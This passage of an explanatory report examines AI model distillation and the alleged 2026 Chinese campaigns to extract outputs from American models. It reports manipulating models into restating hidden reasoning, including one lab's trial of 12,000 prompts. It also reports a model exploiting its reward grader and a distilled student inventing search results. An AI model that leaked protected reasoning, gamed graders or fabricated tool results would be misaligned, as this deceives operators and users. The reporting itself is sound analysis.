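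The 10,750 bilingual examples come from a separate experiment, in which Huang and colleagues tested whether mathematical reasoning would help with other tasks. They chose responses that contained reflection and self-correction, and trained a student model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on them. Experts rated the student's answers to general planning questions higher than before the training, but its accuracy on one test of Chinese factual knowledge fell from 69% to 63%. Its longer reasoning included attempts to use a search engine it did not have, along with made-up results.

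### Why traces are worth more than answers

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of a competition problem about minimising a sum of square roots, where the answer is 12. A student model trained only on the problem and its answer could learn little except that the two go together.

The reasoning trace shows how to reach the answer. The model begins with a geometric picture, switches to calculus, and reduces the sum to √(*n*⁴ + 289). It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and goes back over its steps. Next, it sets the expression equal to a whole number *m*, which gives (*m* − *n*²)(*m* + *n*²) = 289. Since 289 is 17 squared, the only factors that work are 1 and 289, so *n*² is 144 and *n* is 12. The model then puts 12 back into the formula to check that the result is a whole number.

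A student can imitate each of these steps, and many of them apply to other problems. The trace also contains patterns of reasoning that DeepSeek says human-written solutions often leave out, such as doubts about a result that came too easily. It also gives the student more text to learn from. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, while an answer alone may be one or two.

Without traces, a developer can give a model problems and reward correct answers until it finds good reasoning on its own. DeepSeek tried this on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and after more than 10,000 training steps the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size trained on the distilled examples scored 72.6%. A student can therefore get further by imitating good reasoning than by searching for it, at least with this amount of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the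 value of traces, because DeepSeek did not train a third model on answers alone.

OpenAI's o1-mini showed users only a summary of its reasoning trace. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Huang and colleagues prompted the model to expand that summary. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the expanded text matched the hidden reasoning. This may not matter much to the copier, since plausible reasoning that reaches the right answer can be useful training material whether or not o1-mini used it. Huang and colleagues withheld some details of their distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

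### Grading, writing tasks and cleaning data

A teacher can help train a student without writing any of the text that the student imitates. In reinforcement learning, for example, something has to score the student's attempts. DeepSeek's method takes 16 attempts at each question and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

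The grader supplies only a score for each of the 16 attempts. If 4 are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely in future.

A simple program can score answers to mathematics problems. An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct answer, so developers use a model to score it. When DeepSeek trained R1, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It used 66,000 such pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scored R1's helpfulness. Models can learn to exploit such a grader. In one run the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell, and DeepSeek used these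 rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of training.

Teachers can also write the tasks and the tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test cases for them. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept those that caught known wrong solutions. A student can train on these problems indefinitely without further help from the teacher. In a February 2026 paper described by The Straits Times, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to coordinate agents itself.

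Developers can also use a model to edit training data. After human annotators had produced samples of the style it wanted, DeepSeek had V3 translate reasoning that switched between languages and rewrite it to be more readable. This editing adds little knowledge but saves a great deal of human labour. A single project may use all of these methods. In an April 2025 paper that The Straits Times also describes, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models.

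### Cases that strain the definition

Grading is an unclear case of distillation. A score is one of the teacher's outputs, so grading fits the definition, but the student doesn't always learn anything specific to the teacher. If the grader only confirms that the student's answer of 12 matches the answer key, a more basic model could do the job equally well. If the grader decides which of two essays is better, its preferences will shape the student's writing, even though the student never reads a sentence by the teacher. A provider that counts exchanges or tokens would count both requests alike, since each asks for a judgement and returns a few tokens. This matters in practice because Anthropic's allegations against DeepSeek include using Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

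DeepSeek's V3, for example, took in stray chatbot text from the web. The company says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It concedes that V3 may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly, but denies deliberately including such text in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data.

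DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before o1, so that the model's training data could not include reasoning like o1's from the web. The model's AIME score rose to 22.3%, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. A model can therefore learn some of this reasoning without a teacher. The test doesn't show how much V3, a different and much larger model, learned from the OpenAI answers in its training data.

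A developer can also get a teacher's outputs from someone else. Huang and colleagues mention Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that other researchers derived from GPT-3.5. Anyone who trains on Alpaca is distilling GPT-3.5, even if they have never sent OpenAI a request. The same is true of buying transcripts, though the buyer may know less about where the text came from. For example, a company might run a customer-service chatbot on Claude and sell the conversations to a data broker, which sells them to an AI developer. Training a model on those conversations is distillation in the technical sense, but Anthropic would see only a customer-service chatbot, and the developer might believe it had bought conversations between people.

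If the definition of distillation includes intent, a conversation can be ordinary use when it takes place and material for distillation a year later. The Straits Times, citing a person familiar with the discussions, reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection for training begins.

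## The reported distillation campaigns and the evidence for them

Most of the public claims about unlicensed distillation come from the American companies that own the teacher models and the American government. The accusations began with DeepSeek. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI privately raised concerns and began investigating with its partner Microsoft whether DeepSeek had obtained its data without authorisation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. OpenAI also said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

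OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. It tied most distillation on its platform to China and some to Russia. Bloomberg's account of the memo does not include the number of requests. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini in the same month, according to the security and law publication Lawfare.

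On 23 February Anthropic published a count of exchanges for each laboratory it accused, in what Toner called the most detailed of the three companies' reports. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 (about 1% of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

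### Alibaba and Kimi K3

In June Anthropic said in a letter to American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises the letter.

A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic offers to the general public. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the claims "political" or "reckless" and said officials had not justified them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, since Fable had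 gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, because pre-training alone takes weeks or months, but a weaker answer to the claim that some Fable data went into K3. A developer can add distilled examples at the end of training, and if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a laboratory can switch to a new teacher model within a day. The gap may also have been longer than 15 days. Uren notes that Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would restore access to Fable after the American government lifted export controls on it, so some customers must have had access before July.

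### The market in resold access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but people there can buy it from resellers. Uren draws on Zilan Qian's profile of this market for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk or get them past identity checks. Others run "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests to the American provider and hide their origin.

The resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. Anthropic says they also use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Some resellers charge for a frontier model but send the requests to a cheaper one.

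Resellers also sell their customers' conversations to AI developers. Every request and response passes through the transfer station, which can save them. The people who wrote the requests usually don't know. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of such conversations from data vendors and used them for distillation. Buyers don't need an account that the model's provider could close, but they have to trust the reseller about which model wrote the answers.

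Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but the same facts would also fit a company that wanted to profit from reselling American models.

The resale market makes it harder to work out who is behind a request, because tracing the request to a transfer station identifies the reseller but not the customer. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic later linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the electronics company.

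### Anthropic's September figures

In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five. The daily averages below are based on those counts, and the ones for Alibaba and Moonshot assume their campaigns ran for all three months.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
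| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ so much that the totals are a poor guide to which laboratory was busiest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. At that rate, DeepSeek would have taken a little over four hours to pass the total Anthropic reported for it in February.

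The Alibaba figures overlap with those in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. The letter's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average 640,000 a day, well under half the average in the September report. The difference may be because Alibaba's traffic rose sharply after 5 June, and Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic may also have later found traffic that it had missed.

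According to Anthropic, most of these laboratories wanted Claude's reasoning traces. Alibaba asked Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to restate reasoning that the API was supposed to keep hidden. Another laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, tried over 12,000 different requests to see which would reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

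### Claude's answers under other names

Anthropic alleges that two of the laboratories passed their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer who asked Moonshot's Kimi a question would sometimes get an answer that Claude had written, under Kimi's name. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and could extract reasoning traces from them for training.

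DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers, choosing people who used its models through coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model instead, then ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

A laboratory that relays requests to a frontier model would give its customers better answers and collect realistic tasks along with the model's responses. Relaying also puts customers' data at risk. Anthropic says it received passwords for a Russian government database in traffic from DeepSeek. It also says a Kimi user, who it believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic thinks these customers did not know that an American company was processing their data.

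If the allegation is true, the counts also include relayed requests, which served customers at least in part. Anthropic does not say how many of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges or DeepSeek's 12.1 million were relayed, or how many of the relayed exchanges the laboratories kept for training.

### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). Five of the six (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu) are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also say distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6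 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired by distillation.

The advisory goes further than the companies' own reports by listing the models each laboratory distilled. For example, it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for Zhipu, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). However, some of the lists are questionable.

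The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so they can't have contributed to the original R1 or V3.

The agencies might be using "R1" and "V3" to include later versions. Bloomberg noted in February 2026 that DeepSeek had released minor upgrades since R1, and one of these could have used Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025. But this doesn't explain why the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They came out in August and late September 2025, after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled them, so either the period or part of the list is wrong. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough to have helped train the original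 R1, and that is what OpenAI first suspected had happened.

The agencies' list for Moonshot is odd in other ways. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. But Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a more capable model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also says that the vast majority of requests in the ten-day sample of Moonshot's relayed traffic went to Opus, a different Claude model. The agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks, but they don't say how they know which models Moonshot and DeepSeek used.

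### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September, OpenAI published its own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which said that operators had manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July and spiked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern. OpenAI later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users. It said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

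OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was not sure that all the operators were working together. It didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many requests succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3, which it says came out on 16 July. The spike came more than a week later, so those requests can't have helped train K3 as first released. Only the earlier, low-volume activity or activity that OpenAI didn't detect could have done so.

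In October the technology publication The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report is based on anonymous sources and that nobody has independently published logs, account records or training data that would confirm it.

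### What Chinese documents show

The best evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or officials comes from a Reuters review, carried by The Straits Times in November, of more than 300 Chinese documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies had built software to automate the process. Specialist workers prepared the results for training smaller Chinese models.

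These documents describe a practice that might embarrass their writers, who had no reason to invent it, so the review is strong evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. It is much weaker evidence for the secret campaigns. The projects that Reuters describes in detail used o1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mostly to train small models, and some of the researchers published what they did. A published paper that mentions GPT-4o doesn't show whether Alibaba ran thousands of false accounts to reach Claude.

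At least one American company has also trained on a rival's outputs. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. None of the accused Chinese companies has made as direct an admission about the campaigns described here.

### Replies from China

Chinese officials have rejected the allegations without addressing individual cases. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the development of China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). China's Ministry of Commerce called them groundless.

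Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official cited by Reuters, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation, but Anthropic had not yet accused it of relaying customers' requests to Claude. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo in February, and none of the six companies in the advisory immediately responded to Bloomberg in September. Companies often decline to comment on accusations that might lead to sanctions or lawsuits, so this silence isn't evidence that the claims are true.

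An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told the news agency that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How the accusers identified the laboratories

A provider often has to trace an account through resellers to connect it to a laboratory. In February Anthropic said it had used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and had matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. If Anthropic read the metadata correctly, a link to a specific employee is strong evidence. The timing is much weaker evidence by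 itself, because AI companies release models so often that some releases will coincide with the account activity by chance.

The content of the requests may be more revealing than the metadata. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a training program may have to show Claude the code, including which data the program loads. Code that loads Claude's answers would be the most direct evidence that a laboratory trained on them, though Anthropic does not say how much it relied on this kind of evidence.

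Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's September report includes web domains and a network address that other investigators could look up in a case about deceptive dating apps, but it includes nothing similar for the distillation cases. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but that is its own judgement and doesn't help others test them.

Independent researchers have confirmed that the method Anthropic and OpenAI describe worked. In early July, according to Tom's Hardware, they recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The companies acknowledged the problem, and the same attacks then stopped working. The tests took place at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI say the laboratories used the method, but they can't show who else was using it.

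The American agencies' support for Anthropic's account may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities and some of the agencies' claims may come from it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. Its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But Anthropic has named companies and described events in enough detail that a former employee or a customer could contradict it, and falsely accusing a company listed in New York would carry legal risks. The claim that these laboratories made large numbers of disguised requests to Claude is credible, though unproven.

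### What an exchange count leaves out

An exchange is one request and one response, and its size depends on what the request was for, so 151 million exchanges may not amount to 151 million training examples. A coding agent (a model that carries out a programming task in many steps) may send a new request at each step. If a typical task takes 50 steps, 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks. A request to grade an answer is also one exchange, but the response may be only a few tokens long.

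Some exchanges produce no new examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says that in most of them Zhipu sent reasoning traces it had already collected back through Claude to clean them up. A trace could then count twice, once when Zhipu collected it and again when Claude cleaned it.

Other exchanges fail. OpenAI described the 16,000 requests it reported as attempts that did not necessarily succeed. Even a successful response may be filtered out before training.

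The counts can also be too low. They include only traffic that the provider detected and attributed. They also leave out any transcripts a laboratory bought from resellers, because the provider recorded those exchanges as someone else's. This is presumably why Anthropic gives no figure for SenseTime. An increase from one report to the next could mean that the laboratories are collecting more or that the provider is getting better at detecting them.

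The agencies count tokens instead, which is closer to measuring the amount of text. The "billions" they report would be a tiny part of the data used to pre-train a frontier model, but could be a lot for fine-tuning. DeepSeek's whole distillation set for R1 was about 4.3 billion tokens. The agencies treat the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but volume alone can't establish that. Establishing it would require comparing models trained with the distilled data to similar models trained without it.

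## How much capability a distilled model gains

The September advisory from the American agencies, as quoted by CyberScoop, says that Chinese companies' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". Read literally, this is a claim about the companies' plans. The dispute is over a stronger claim, that their models would be far worse without American models' outputs and that their own research and computing power could not make up the difference. Either claim could be true without the other. A company could build its plans around distillation and gain little from it, or use it only for one short step of training that it couldn't do without.

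### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early results suggested that distillation transferred very little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of publicly available ChatGPT conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

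On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. After training it did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT on a second attempt (83%). In one example, the best student compared two algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss this kind of error.

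Narrower training worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and trained other student models on them.

| Training data | Score of the 7-billion-parameter model | Score of the 13-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
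| ChatGPT's imitations of the test questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, and that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. They acknowledged that they had used simple methods to collect their data, and that using the teacher for reinforcement learning might work better.

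### What reasoning traces add

Copiers can now start from much stronger base models. They can also train on long reasoning traces and discard those that lead to a wrong answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much the traces add, a comparison that DeepSeek did not make when it distilled R1. The paper fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and tests it on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

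| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The untuned model scored so low that it may have failed partly by formatting its answers incorrectly, so the second row is a fairer starting point. Compared with that row, training on traces multiplied the GSM8K score by at least 15 but raised the MATH score by only about 5 points at most. The small student seems to have learned much less from traces on the harder problems.

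Larger students gain more from the same data. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples. On the AIME mathematics competition, the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the smallest student scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

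Traces also take more computing power to train on, because they are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether that power would be better used to train a larger student. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, trained students with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. For a given amount of computation, training on ordinary answers was usually the best choice or close to it. Traces were among the best choices only for open-ended tasks and students with at least 7 billion parameters.

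A model that carries out tasks on websites gains more from a teacher's traces when the teacher writes down more of its reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on full traces completed 41.5% of test tasks, and one trained with the reasoning removed completed 33.6%. When the teacher had a larger budget for thinking, its student completed only 24.4%. The paper attributes this to the teacher doing more of its reasoning internally and writing only a summary.

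A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many teacher-student pairs and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. Students seem to learn best from reasoning that is not too far from their own. This weakens the idea that a Chinese developer needs the best American model as a teacher, at least for the kinds of reasoning in these tests.

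More data seems to help. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that student models kept improving as they trained on more traces, even ones chosen at random, though they gained the most from difficult problems that needed long reasoning. Developers therefore have a reason to keep collecting traces after the first thousand good examples.

All these students are far smaller than DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show how much a leading Chinese model gains from millions of Claude's answers. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the 151 million the laboratories collected. It also says that distillation can help a student reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would be an important exception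 to the 2023 finding that students improve only on tasks close to their training data. But Anthropic's September report doesn't name the student model or give the tests, the scores or the number of exchanges, which could be 100 million or 10,000.

### What 151 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic's count of exchanges for Alibaba can be used to estimate a price, but the estimate depends on how long each exchange is. Epoch AI uses 10,000 tokens, a figure suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. MeriTalk's summary of the American agencies' advisory refers to billions of tokens across millions of interactions, which suggests something closer to 1,000 tokens each. A coding agent might send 50,000 tokens of code and history to get 1,000 tokens back.

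The table assumes list prices for Claude Opus of $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million tokens received.

| Tokens sent and received per exchange | Price per exchange | Price of 151 million exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 and 500 | $0.015 | $2.3 million |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | $0.15 | $23 million |
| 50,000 and 1,000 | $0.275 | $42 million |

Alibaba probably wouldn't have paid this much. At the resellers' usual discount of 70% to 90%, the middle estimate falls to between $2 million and $7 million.

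At list price, the middle estimate is about four times what DeepSeek says it spent on training V3, but a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system. A useful dataset could also be much smaller. One as large as the set DeepSeek used to distil R1 would cost about $108,000 at $25 per million tokens. Claude's answers are therefore cheap compared with training a frontier model, but Alibaba still has to pre-train Qwen.

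Outputs from frontier models may replace work that human experts would otherwise do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that Western laboratories pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts too, and the essay suggests that its laboratories distil mainly because models are far cheaper and easier to work with. Zyphra distils for the same reason.

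### What the student still has to learn for itself

The same essay argues that people overestimate how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. In its view, distilled data mostly gives a model a "cold start", meaning enough skill to solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins. If the model solves none, every attempt gets the same score and the training has nothing to strengthen. Once it solves some, it improves by learning from its own attempts, and the essay attributes the large gains to this stage. The main difficulties in this stage are building varied tasks and graders that the model can't exploit, and a collection of Claude's answers doesn't solve them. The cold start is also optional, since DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently.

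A related objection is that imitating a model trained by reinforcement learning is known to work badly over many steps, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes. A student model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and can't recover from its mistakes would finish 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. Practising on its own attempts could teach the student to recover.

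These are good reasons to doubt that distillation alone could produce a frontier model, but a cold start may still be important. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student did far better than a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone. *NaturalThoughts* also cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning doesn't expand the reasoning a model is already capable of, while a teacher's traces can add new kinds of reasoning for reinforcement learning to build on. If so, the quality of the cold start could limit what the later training achieves.

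A teacher model can also help with the parts of reinforcement learning that the essay describes as hardest. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments, and that Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Some of this looks more like ordinary use of a coding assistant than distillation, but a laboratory that lost access to Claude would lose this help either way.

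Epoch AI's estimate, which falls between the two sides, suggests that distillation could let a developer match broad frontier capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and the results vary widely by test. Distilling R1 into Qwen saved the equivalent of several times the pre-training computation on GPQA, but several orders of magnitude on MATH. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, look nearly as good in some comparisons. For example, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

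A several-fold saving would be more than a supplement, but these companies would still depend on their own chips and research for the rest.

### Why a lag of some months fits both accounts

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The British government's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

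Distillation could explain a lag of this size, because a laboratory has to wait for an American release, collect answers, train on them and test the result, which could easily take months. But a laboratory with fewer chips would also fall behind without distilling anything, and it could still learn from its rivals in other ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Chinese developers can adopt methods that American companies have already proven, buy similar training environments more cheaply, read published research, hear gossip or benefit from espionage.

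Some researchers have tried to estimate the effect of distillation by comparing China's expected lag with its actual one. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reports that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. The observed lag is about six and a half months, and 80,000 Hours attributes the shorter lag to distillation. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

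These figures may not be independent evidence. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1, or four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months and each is worth the same amount of time, then half the gap is two doublings, or exactly four times the chips. The subtraction also counts everything other than computing power, including better algorithms, as an effect of distillation. ChinaTalk gives almost the same figures, six to seven months with American help and 13 to 14 without it, but attributes the difference to all forms of following, of which distillation is only one.

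SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which supports stronger protection for American models, concedes that "convergence does not establish causation". By its reading of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November. Most of the catching up therefore happened before any campaign for which Anthropic has published a count. Distillation may still have contributed, since OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek used its models before R1's release. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up through loopholes in chip export controls as well as distillation.

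The lag is also hard to measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models weeks or months apart and the scores rarely match exactly, so the measured lag depends partly on which models one compares. A change of a month or two could mean very little.

### Telling the two accounts apart

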